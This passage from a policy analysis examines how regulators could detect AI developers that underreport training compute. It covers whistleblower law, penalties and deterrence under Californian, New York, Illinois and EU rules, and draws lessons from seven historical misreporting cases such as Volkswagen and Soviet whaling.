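The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its main protections to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would exclude most cluster engineers and finance staff. A covered employee may report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or any violation of the act. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

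San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that many insiders would have no protection because of their job title or because they noticed a problem before it caused serious harm. The criticism about job titles is fair for SB 53's special protections. But SB 53 also protects reports of violations that have caused no harm, and other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

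An engineer who isn't a covered employee therefore needs reasonable cause to believe that the false compute figure reveals a breach of some law. Whether it does depends on the figure and the jurisdiction. On a plain reading, the rules apply as follows.

| True and reported compute | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| True total above the threshold, reported total below | A breach if the developer skipped the required publications | A breach of the duty to notify |
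| Both above | Probably no breach of SB 53 | Probably a breach, because the documentation is wrong |
| Both below | No breach of SB 53 | Probably a breach, unless the model is exempt as open source |

An engineer who knows only that the figure is false may not know which row applies. In the version of the example run that is ten times larger, an engineer who has seen the hardware-based total of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, and knows that the developer has published nothing, has good grounds to suspect a breach in California. An engineer who knows only that a slide gave 26 days instead of 30 has much weaker grounds. A law that protected any honest report of a materially false compute figure would spare engineers this legal analysis.

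European law comes closer to that. Its Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects people, including contractors and suppliers' staff, who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, which could include splitting a training run to avoid the threshold. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online channel that accepts anonymous reports. According to *Frontier AI Regulations*, a summary by the American AI evaluator METR, the safety chapter of the European code of practice also covers whistleblower protection, and the chapter's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

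European law may do little to help an engineer in San Francisco against an American employer. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include foreign regulators, so a covered employee who told the AI Office about a false European filing might have to rely on other laws. The list also leaves out journalists, who revealed 14% of the frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues.

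New York and Illinois, whose AI laws resemble SB 53, already had general laws protecting employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a public body. These laws leave the same gap as in California, because neither state yet requires developers to file a compute figure.

At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law in AI work, or serious dangers to public safety, health or national security. No federal law requires developers to report training compute, so the bill would rarely protect an employee who revealed only that a figure was false, though it might if the false figure concealed smuggled chips. The legal publisher CEB described federal proposals on AI as "stalled" in *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (January 2026).

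### Why people who know may stay silent

SB 53 offers employees no reward for reporting violations. Only the attorney general can sue for its penalties, which apply to large developers and reach at most $1 million per violation, so an employee can't sue on the state's behalf for a share of the money (a qui tam suit). If California paid 10–30% of the penalty, as the SEC's whistleblower programme does in large cases, an engineer would receive $100,000 to $300,000 for a violation that drew the maximum penalty. Some engineers at leading developers hold shares worth far more, and reporting a violation could reduce their value. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says that SB 53 doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, and that disputes over its remedies are likely to make lawsuits long and expensive.

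Confidentiality agreements can discourage employees from reporting even when a court wouldn't enforce them. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but an employee who isn't sure whether a report qualifies may not want to risk making it. Anonymity offers less protection when few people know the secret. If only five people had seen the true token count, their employer could probably guess who had reported it.

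A developer can also limit how many people know by dividing the work. One team could train the model, another could generate its data and a third could prepare the filing, without any of them seeing the total. Companies have ordinary reasons to do this, such as protecting trade secrets. But if each person who could recognise a false report has a 1% chance of tipping someone off within a year, cutting their number from fifty to five lowers the chance of a tip in that year from 39% to 4.9%.

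Some tips will be honest mistakes. An engineer on the example run might see 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP on the cluster's monitoring screen and 9.0 × 10^24 in the technical documentation, and conclude that the company was lying. The difference could come from recomputed activations, which the European guidelines let the developer leave out. Suppose that five of 100 developers file false figures and each has a 39% chance of producing a tip, while each of the 95 honest developers has a 5% chance of producing a mistaken one. The regulator would receive about two correct tips and five mistaken ones. It would need to treat each tip as a reason to check particular records, such as the dates of a job or the name of a data centre, and protect employees whether or not their tips were correct.

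Automation may reduce the number of witnesses further. If AI agents launched the training jobs, repaired the software after crashes and compiled the compute total, only a few people might know the true size of a run that once needed dozens of engineers. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record which agent started each job, but someone outside that small group would have to read them.

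## Detection odds, penalties and deterrence

A developer that thinks about filing a false compute figure has to consider what would happen if someone exposed it, as well as how likely that is. Gary Becker, an American economist, combined the two in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated offenders as people who compare the gain from an offence with its expected cost. On that view, a false report pays unless:

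detection probability × penalty > gain

Suppose a false report is worth $20 million to the developer. This invented figure exceeds the $14.4 million cost of the example run, so it may be too high if the developer only avoids paperwork and safety tests, but it could be far too low if the developer gets a model to market months earlier.

A fine of $1 million cannot deter this developer, even if detection is certain. The European maximum for a large company is 3% of turnover, which would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. A fine of that size deters once the chance of detection exceeds 3.3%. The table treats one euro as equal to one dollar.

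| Penalty | Detection needed if the developer keeps the gain | Detection needed if it also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Cannot deter | 95% |
| $3 million | Cannot deter | 87% |
| $15 million | Cannot deter | 57% |
| $60 million | 33% | 25% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.2% |

Taking away what a developer gained by underreporting adds a lot to deterrence when the fine is small and almost nothing when it is large. The European, Californian and New York penalty provisions don't require a developer to hand over that gain, except that New York can collect unpaid fees.

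Studies of fraud roughly suggest that employees reveal about 6% of all corporate frauds. If they revealed underreported compute at the same rate, their tips alone would exceed the 3.3% chance of detection needed for deterrence at the maximum fine. But deterrence depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to be caught, and managers who have limited a secret to five people may believe that nobody will find out.

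### Combining several checks

Suppose a verifier has three checks that would expose a false report 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496

The combined chance of detection is about 50% if the three checks are independent, but lower if they share a weakness. A verifier might compare the two formulas, add up the steps in the job log and read the technical documentation, when all three depend on a log that the developer has falsified. The second and third checks might then catch only reports that the first would have caught anyway, and the combined chance would be 30%.

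Suppose, as an intermediate case, that half of all false logs are good enough to defeat every check, and that the three checks catch 60%, 40% and 20% of the other half. Each check has the same average success rate as before, but together they expose only 40% of false reports.

| How the checks are related | Combined detection | Fine needed to outweigh a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | $40 million |
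| All defeated by half of the false logs | 40% | $50 million |
| Weaker checks add nothing to the first | 30% | $67 million |

A $45 million fine would therefore deter the developer in the first case but not in the other two. The verifier could strengthen deterrence more by adding one record from someone else, such as a cloud bill, than by running a fourth test on the log. If the three existing checks together have a 30% chance of catching underreporting, adding an independent check with a 20% chance raises the total to 44%.

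A developer that is caught may still avoid paying a fine. If the combined odds of detection are 50%, the regulator proves its case 60% of the time, and courts uphold 80% of its fines, the developer has a 24% chance of paying. The fine needed to deter it then doubles to about $84 million. All these percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often any of the checks would expose a false compute report.

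### Random inspections

So far we have treated the chance of detection as fixed, but a regulator chooses how often to inspect, and a developer may take that into account. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir survey the mathematics of such situations in *Inspection Games* (2002). Developers cheat if the regulator never inspects, but if it always inspects, they comply and the regulator is wasting money. Neither side can settle on a predictable choice, so in equilibrium both randomise and some cheating remains.

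Suppose an audit costs the regulator $500,000 and exposes a false figure half the time, and the regulator values each exposure at $20 million. With a gain of $20 million and a fine of $600 million, the equilibrium is:

- Share of reports audited: 20 ÷ (0.5 × 600) = 6.7%
- Share of reports that are false: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 20) = 5%

Because the fine appears only in the first line, doubling it would lead the regulator to audit half as often, and developers would cheat as much as before. Cheaper or more accurate audits would reduce cheating, because the regulator would find them worthwhile even when few reports are false.

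The regulator can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call inspector leadership. If it announced that it would audit 7% of reports at random, a false report would cost the developer $21 million on average and gain it $20 million, so the developer would comply. The audits would cost about $35,000 per report filed. The promise is hard to keep because each audit looks like a waste of money once every developer complies. A legal duty to carry out random audits would solve that problem.

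The AI Office could apply this idea to models below the European threshold by requesting the technical documentation of a random sample each year. Random selection doesn't require prior suspicion, and developers can't evade it by learning which warning signs to avoid. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, however, no inspection rate would deter underreporting, because the expected penalty would be $500,000 even if the regulator audited every report.

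### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) argues that offenders who come forward should pay slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. If the chance of detection is 10% and the fine is $600 million, a developer that stays silent will pay $60 million on average. It would therefore report itself if the penalty for doing so were $55 million. Deterrence hardly changes, because a developer deciding whether to cheat now expects to lose $55 million instead of $60 million. The regulator also saves the cost of an investigation.

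The discount would be most useful when a developer discovers an honest mistake after filing, such as four missing days in the example run. If correcting the figure exposed the company to the full fine, its lawyers might advise it to wait. The discount should end once an investigation starts, or developers would wait to see whether they were investigated before correcting their figures.

Under the New York law, a developer that files false information in its disclosure statement can be liable for $1,000 a day until it corrects it, so an early correction saves money. The European rules don't mention self-reporting, but the Commission has to consider how long an infringement lasted. California's maximum penalty of $1 million leaves little room for a self-reporting discount. At a 10% chance of detection, staying silent would cost an average of $100,000, so a developer would come forward only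 if the penalty for doing so were lower than that.

### Certainty and severity

In Becker's simplest case, a 5% chance of a $600 million fine deters as well as a 50% chance of a $60 million one, since both cost $30 million on average. Raising a fine is cheaper than hiring inspectors, so the theory seems to imply that penalties should be rare and enormous.

However, Daniel Nagin, an American criminologist, reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Lengthening already long prison sentences seemed to add little deterrence. Becker had noted that people with experience of the courts also thought certainty mattered more, a view that fits his model only if offenders like taking risks.

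Most of this research concerns individuals who commit ordinary crimes, and a company with a legal department may weigh the risks more carefully. But if fines are rare, the manager who approves a false figure may have left before one is imposed. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a review of studies of companies by Sally Simpson and colleagues, found the clearest effects when authorities combined several measures, and weaker evidence for measures used alone. This gives some support to spending on checks before raising fines, at least where fines already exceed the gain from underreporting.

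### What the current laws punish

| Law | Is a false compute figure punishable in itself? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in an answer to a request; probably also in a notification or required documentation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Only if it also misleads about catastrophic risk or the developer's safety framework | $1 million per violation |
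| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, unless the disclosure form asks for it | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a false disclosure |
| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California, unless the disclosure form asks for it | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Only the European penalties are large enough to deter the developer in the example. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the act's provision on fines, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, or that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" when asked. The AI Office can therefore ask for an estimate that was never filed, and the developer can be fined if its answer is wrong. A developer that privately estimated 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for its model, but knows that the total that counts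 is 1.04 × 10^25, would have to correct the figure or give a false answer.

The maximum fine for misleading the Commission is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For misleading a national authority, which supervises other parts of the act, the maximum is only €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*. But a provider with turnover below €500 million can be fined at most €15 million for misleading the Commission, which is less than the $20 million gain. It is also unclear from Article 101 whether a provider's turnover includes its parent's. For a subsidiary with a turnover of €100 million in a group with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum could be €15 million or €600 million.

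The American laws mostly punish the consequences of a false compute figure. If California's definition covers a developer that falsely claims to be below 10^26 FLOP, the developer breaks the law by failing to publish and send the required documents. In one year, it might miss six of them: a safety framework, a transparency report for one model and four quarterly risk summaries. If a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $6 million. In New York, the maximum for the same six documents would be $16 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. Both totals are below the assumed gain, and a court might count fewer violations.

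If a developer declares one frontier model, hides another, and says that it applies its framework to all its frontier models, it also makes a false statement about compliance, which all three states forbid.

The civil penalties in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up below that threshold would have to publish a transparency report if it trained a model ten times the size of the example run, at a cost of about $144 million in chip rental. If it didn't publish one, neither act's penalties would apply.

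Legislators in California and New York cut these maximums to a tenth of their original amounts. Amendments to SB 53 lowered its penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's maximums were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Of the original amounts, only the $30 million penalty could have deterred a false report worth $20 million to the developer, and only if the chance of detection was above 67%.

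New York's daily penalty is even smaller, at $1,000 under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. If the disclosure form asked for training compute, the penalties for a false answer would take about 55 years to reach $20 million. The attorney general might also treat a false statement as a failure to file a compliant document, which would trigger the larger penalties.

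### Who checks the American figures

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, also relied on outsiders to describe which models the law covers, citing analysts' estimates that only a few exceeded the threshold.

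From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the enacted law doesn't. Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

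The auditor checks compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and the audit provision doesn't mention training compute. Still, an auditor can hardly confirm that a developer reported on every frontier model without asking how it decided which models were above 10^26 FLOP. If a developer declared one model and left out another with a true total of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, the auditor could ask for the second model's job logs and chip-hours. But a company that claims none of its models crosses the threshold isn't a frontier developer by its own account and won't hire an auditor, so the audit can't expose a false report that avoids the law altogether.

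The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. Accountants can trace an invoice, but few could judge whether 25% utilisation is plausible. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that a developer that fails to have the audit done can face the same penalties as for a missing document.

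The enforcement record is too short to show whether these laws deter underreporting. New York and Illinois can't have penalised anyone yet, because their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The Commission has had the power to fine providers only since 2 August 2026. California's law has been in force since January 2026. But in November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing it, still listed which companies to cover among the choices the state had to make. A penalty that depended on a disputed compute figure would be surprising this early.

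### Honest mistakes and excessive fines

High penalties can punish honest developers. If the true total is equally likely to be anywhere within the European margin of error, a developer that honestly estimates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP has a 31% chance of having exceeded the threshold. An automatic $600 million fine would cost that developer $186 million on average. To avoid the risk, it might stop training early or submit a notification that wasn't required, neither of which would make the model safer.

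To avoid punishing honest mistakes, the laws consider the developer's state of mind. European fines require intent or negligence, and the American bans on false statements exempt those made reasonably and in good faith. This also protects a dishonest developer whose false figure looks like a mistake, unless the verifier can show that someone knew it was false.

Fines can also be too large to be believable. European fines must be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. A developer that left 4% of the example run out of its total might reasonably doubt that it would ever pay $600 million. If it expected to pay $60 million instead, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 3.3% to 33%. The Commission could make its threats more credible by publishing a scale of fines for different sizes and causes of error and applying it consistently.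 A small company can't lose more than its assets, so a developer with $5 million can lose at most $5 million.

### Personal liability and market access

The penalties in Article 101, SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on the company, so its shareholders pay the fines, while the managers who approved the false figure may keep their bonuses. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify company accounts in the US, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or 20 if the false certification was wilful. A similar rule for training compute would give one senior person a strong reason to check the reported number of days before signing. The rule would have to specify a senior manager, because companies could otherwise leave the signature, and the legal risk, to an engineer who had seen only part of the run.

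Losing a market could cost a developer more than a fine would. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, would lose about $11 million in revenue for each day off the European market, and two days' losses would exceed the gain from the false report. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but that would also hurt customers who depend on it, so the threat is harder to carry out over a disputed calculation. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. New York's specific penalty for operating without one is again $1,000 a day.

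*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes making market access depend on regulatory approval. A developer would need permission before training a model above a compute threshold and again before releasing it, as aircraft makers need certification before selling a new type of plane. The regulator would see the plan, the timetable and the training itself, so it could check the developer's reported compute against its own records. But a developer that falsely forecast a run below the threshold would never enter the process. The paper lists unapproved internal use of models among the proposal's main enforcement problems and calls for urgent research on tracking compute.

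None of these penalties works against a state. If a government hides a training run from the other parties to a treaty, no court can fine it 3% of its revenue. The penalty is whatever the other parties do in response, which could include imposing trade sanctions, cutting off chip supplies or resuming their own training. Researchers first developed inspection games for arms control, which has the same problem, and the calculation still applies with the response in place of the fine. A threat to resume training deters only a state that would rather keep the treaty than take the lead it expects from cheating.

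## How firms and states hid regulated quantities, and how they were caught

Nobody has publicly caught an AI developer giving a regulator a false compute figure, but inspectors and researchers have exposed false reports of many other regulated quantities. In seven well-documented cases, companies misreported fuel economy, fish catches and exhaust gases, and states submitted inaccurate reports on plutonium, uranium, whales and an ozone-destroying chemical.

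### Hyundai and Kia: picking the best test results

Carmakers test their own cars for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on rollers in a laboratory. They set the rollers' resistance to match the force that slows the car on the road. To measure that force, they let the car coast in neutral on a track and time how quickly it loses speed. If their measurement is too low, the car burns less fuel in the laboratory than it will on the road.

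In 2012 the EPA ran its own coasting tests on cars from many manufacturers and found that the forces slowing Hyundai and Kia cars were higher than the companies had reported. EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) lists the choices behind the low figures. The companies tested only at temperatures at which their cars coasted further, and prepared the tyres for the best result. They also picked favourable results from many tests instead of averaging them, and in some cases relied mostly on runs with a tailwind.

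Hyundai and Kia corrected the ratings of about 900,000 cars from the 2011 to 2013 model years, a third of their US sales in that period, according to WardsAuto's *Hyundai, Kia to Restate Fuel Economy After EPA Determines Tests Faulty* (2012). Most ratings fell by only one or two miles per gallon. In 2014 the companies agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and spend about $50 million on preventing a repeat. They also gave up emission credits worth over $200 million that they had earned with the false figures, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*. The penalty, spending and lost credits together came to about $300 for each of the 1.2 million cars in the case.

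Hyundai (2014) argued that the rules gave carmakers wide latitude over test conditions, and also blamed a data-processing error. The first argument is somewhat persuasive, since no single choice on the EPA's list looks outrageous. But honest errors should fall on both sides of the true value, and these choices all favoured the companies.

A developer could do the same with utilisation. Suppose the developer of the example run measures utilisation 20 times, and the readings average 40% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest reading would typically be about 38.1%, which gives a hardware-based figure of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. Every reading would be genuine, so a verifier would need the other 19 readings or its own measurement to detect the problem.

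Until Hyundai and Kia reformed their testing, the settlement required audits by a separate team with no access to the original test data. Similarly, auditors who re-estimate training compute without knowing the reported figure can't adjust their assumptions to match it.

### Carlos Rafael: one fish under another's name

American fishing quotas limit how many pounds of each species a business may land. Officials cannot easily watch boats at sea, so they compare the captain's report of each trip with the weekly report of the dealer who bought the fish. Carlos Rafael, who ran one of the largest fishing businesses in the country, owned both the boats and the dealer, so both reports came from his own businesses. Between 2012 and January 2016, he misreported about 782,812 pounds of fish, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of One of the Nation's Largest Commercial Fishing Businesses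 Sentenced*. He reported cod, sole and other tightly restricted species as haddock or another fish for which he had plenty of quota.

*Affidavit of Special Agent Ronald Mullet in Support of Criminal Complaint* traces one boat's catch through the paperwork. On 25 January 2016 the *Hera II* landed a load of dabs, a restricted flatfish.

| Document | Who relied on it | Species recorded |
|---|---|---|
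| Captain's trip report | Regulator | Haddock |
| Dealer's weekly report | Regulator | Haddock, 4,595 pounds |
| Dealer's purchase invoice | Rafael's own companies | Haddock, 4,595 pounds |
| Shipping paper to a New York buyer | The buyer | Dabs |

The regulator's comparison found nothing wrong because Rafael controlled both reports. When undercover agents asked how he kept the true species from appearing elsewhere, he replied, "Very easy, we own the boats." A developer that trains in its own data centre can similarly make its job logs and chip-hour records agree.

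Rafael exposed himself in 2015, when he tried to sell the business for $175 million. Its accounts showed assets of about $21 million, and agents posing as criminal buyers asked him to justify the price. He took out a ledger marked "Cash". That ledger and the shipping papers were accurate because his New York customer was paying for particular fish and wanted to receive them. Similarly, a developer that understates its tokens to a regulator still needs the true step count to restart training after a crash, and may want to show investors the true size of its run.

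The regulator's own files may have contained evidence of the mislabeling, because dealers have to report prices as well as weights. Haddock was selling at auction for $1.52 a pound that day, but the invoice priced most of the supposed haddock at $2.75, close to the price of dabs. If Rafael's bookkeeper entered the invoice price, the regulator could have seen that it was 81% above the auction price. Comparing revenue with chip-hours could expose training booked as inference in much the same way.

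Rafael told the agents that everybody in the company knew about the scheme and that it had gone on for more than thirty years. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. In a later civil settlement, he paid a further $3 million and had to leave commercial fishing, and 17 of his captains accepted suspensions, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Details of the Settlement of the Government's Civil Case Against Carlos Rafael*.

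### Volkswagen: clean only during the test

The United States limits nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected official tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. The laboratory measurements were real, but in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

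Two official testing programmes missed this because both used the kind of test that the software detected. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that manufacturers had to retest cars after selling them, and that the EPA tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. European regulators, who relied more on government testing before sale, also missed it.

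The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, made the discovery while trying to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean on the road. It expected cars built to the stricter American limits to prove this, and paid West Virginia University about $69,387 to test three of them. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the laboratory a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and a Passat 0.016, both well under the limit of 0.044. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). A BMW in the same study could meet the limit, so diesel technology was not at fault.

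The university tested the cars in the spring of 2013 and delivered its final report in May 2014. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and began a voluntary recall that December. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The company later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It also agreed to plead guilty to charges that included obstruction of justice for destroying documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*.

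A compute verifier could repeat the regulators' mistake by measuring a cluster only on dates announced in advance, or re-running only the code the developer chose to supply. Either measurement could be accurate and still miss the training run. Days after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers it might add tests outside the standard procedure.

### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave its first declaration of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert such material to weapons. The declaration listed about 90 grams of plutonium, and North Korea said it had separated all of it from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

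IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the dust in the laboratory where the work had taken place. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so inspectors can work out when the separation happened from the amount that has built up since. At that rate, about 5% of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium after one year, 9% after two and 14% after three.

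The samples pointed to plutonium separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that should have come from the same operation. Within months the inspectors knew the declaration was false, but they couldn't tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, they asked to visit two sites that appeared from American satellite images to hold undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

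This was the quickest of the seven detections, but it shows that a contradiction can prove a record wrong without revealing the true amount. Similarly, a verifier who finds that one saved copy of a model doesn't follow from the previous one would know that the training record was wrong, but not how much compute was missing. Finding that out would require further access, which a state can refuse.

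### Iraq's undeclared enrichment

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. But from about 1982, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium used large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions, so that the lighter isotope needed for a weapon followed a tighter curve than the heavier one. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. Western intelligence agencies didn't recognise that the plant at Tarmiya was built to enrich uranium, despite its unusually large electricity supply. Iraq planned to install 90 separators there, but only a small fraction were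 working when the Gulf War of 1991 stopped the programme.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear programme and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq's first declarations, in April 1991, omitted its uranium enrichment work. A defector then described the work to American officials, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military site while guards fired warning shots. Samples from Tuwaitha also contained uranium whose isotopes didn't fit the declared work. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes.

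Documents then became far more useful to the inspectors. In September 1991 they seized some that described work on a weapon. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq handed over a huge collection of further records, which confirmed a plan to take weapons material from the reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting. The early inspections had checked whether declared material was in place, and the inspectors had no right to look for anything else. An auditor who checks only a developer's declared clusters has the same limitation.

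### Soviet whaling

The International Whaling Commission limited whale catches after 1946 and protected some species entirely. Member states reported their own catches. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,204 whales between 1948 and 1979 and left 178,811 of them, about a third, out of the reports.

The errors for protected species were much larger than the error in the total. In the Southern Hemisphere, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpback whales but killed more than 48,000. It also overreported its catch of fin whales, which it could take legally, to account for some of the whales it caught illegally. As with Rafael's haddock, these false entries made the overall quantity look more plausible than it would have if the illegal catch had simply been left out.

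Each factory ship carried hundreds of people, so thousands knew what the fleets were catching. Scientists in other countries also had reason to be suspicious, because humpbacks almost disappeared from the coasts of Australia and New Zealand in the early 1960s. But there was no proof until 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Alexei Yablokov, an environmental adviser to the Russian president, disclosed the fraud. Former Soviet whaling scientists had kept original catch records, one of them in his potato cellar, and researchers used these to correct the official figures for each species.

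This case is discouraging for compute because so many witnesses disclosed nothing for about 45 years. The Soviet state could punish anyone who spoke and control where they went, which a company can't do. But its scientists kept the records, and requiring developers to preserve detailed job logs for many years would help anyone who came forward late.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, banned almost all new production worldwide from 2010. Countries report their production each year, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006.

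The amount of CFC-11 in the air should therefore have kept falling at a steady or increasing rate. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012, and calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators couldn't easily explain a sudden increase, so somebody was probably making more of the gas.

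Stations far from any factory could show that emissions had increased, but not exactly where. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used frequent readings from South Korea and Japan. The readings rose when the wind came from certain directions, and computer models of the weather traced the extra gas back to its source. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The rest may have come from places with no suitable station downwind.

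Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level. Nobody has shown that the national government knew the figures it reported were wrong. Companies may have hidden the production from their own regulator, in which case the government reported false figures in good faith. A government that reports its developers' training compute under a treaty could also report false figures without knowing it.

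### What exposed the seven cases

The times below run from the first known false report or undeclared activity to exposure.

| Case | Route | Time to exposure | What exposed it | What established the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Kia | Favourable choice of method | About 2 years | Regulator's own track tests | New tests |
| Rafael | False category | 4 years, or over 30 by his own account | Undercover buyers | His ledger and shipping papers |
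| Volkswagen | Different operation during tests | About 7 years | University's road tests | Further tests |
| North Korea | Understated total | A few months | Isotopes in inspectors' samples | Nothing so far |
| Iraq | Undeclared sites | About 9 years | Defector and inspectors after a war | Seized and surrendered documents |
| Soviet whaling | False totals and categories | About 45 years | Former officials and scientists | Original catch records |
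| CFC-11 | Undeclared production | About 5 years | Measurements of the air | The same measurements, in part |

In all seven cases, the breakthrough came from a measurement or a person that the reporting company or state didn't control, and the forms it had filed were never enough. This includes Rafael's case, because he produced the evidence himself only after mistaking the agents for buyers. Four cases began with a physical measurement, and in three of those the people measuring chose their own conditions instead of accepting the standard test or the declared account.

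Internal records revealed more than measurements did, once somebody had a reason to look and the power to obtain them. Catch records gave the number of whales caught, Rafael's papers gave the true species of his fish, and documents revealed more about Iraq's plans for a weapon than any sample could. These were the records people needed for their jobs, not the versions prepared for a regulator. Measurements were better at showing that a report was wrong than at providing a complete account.

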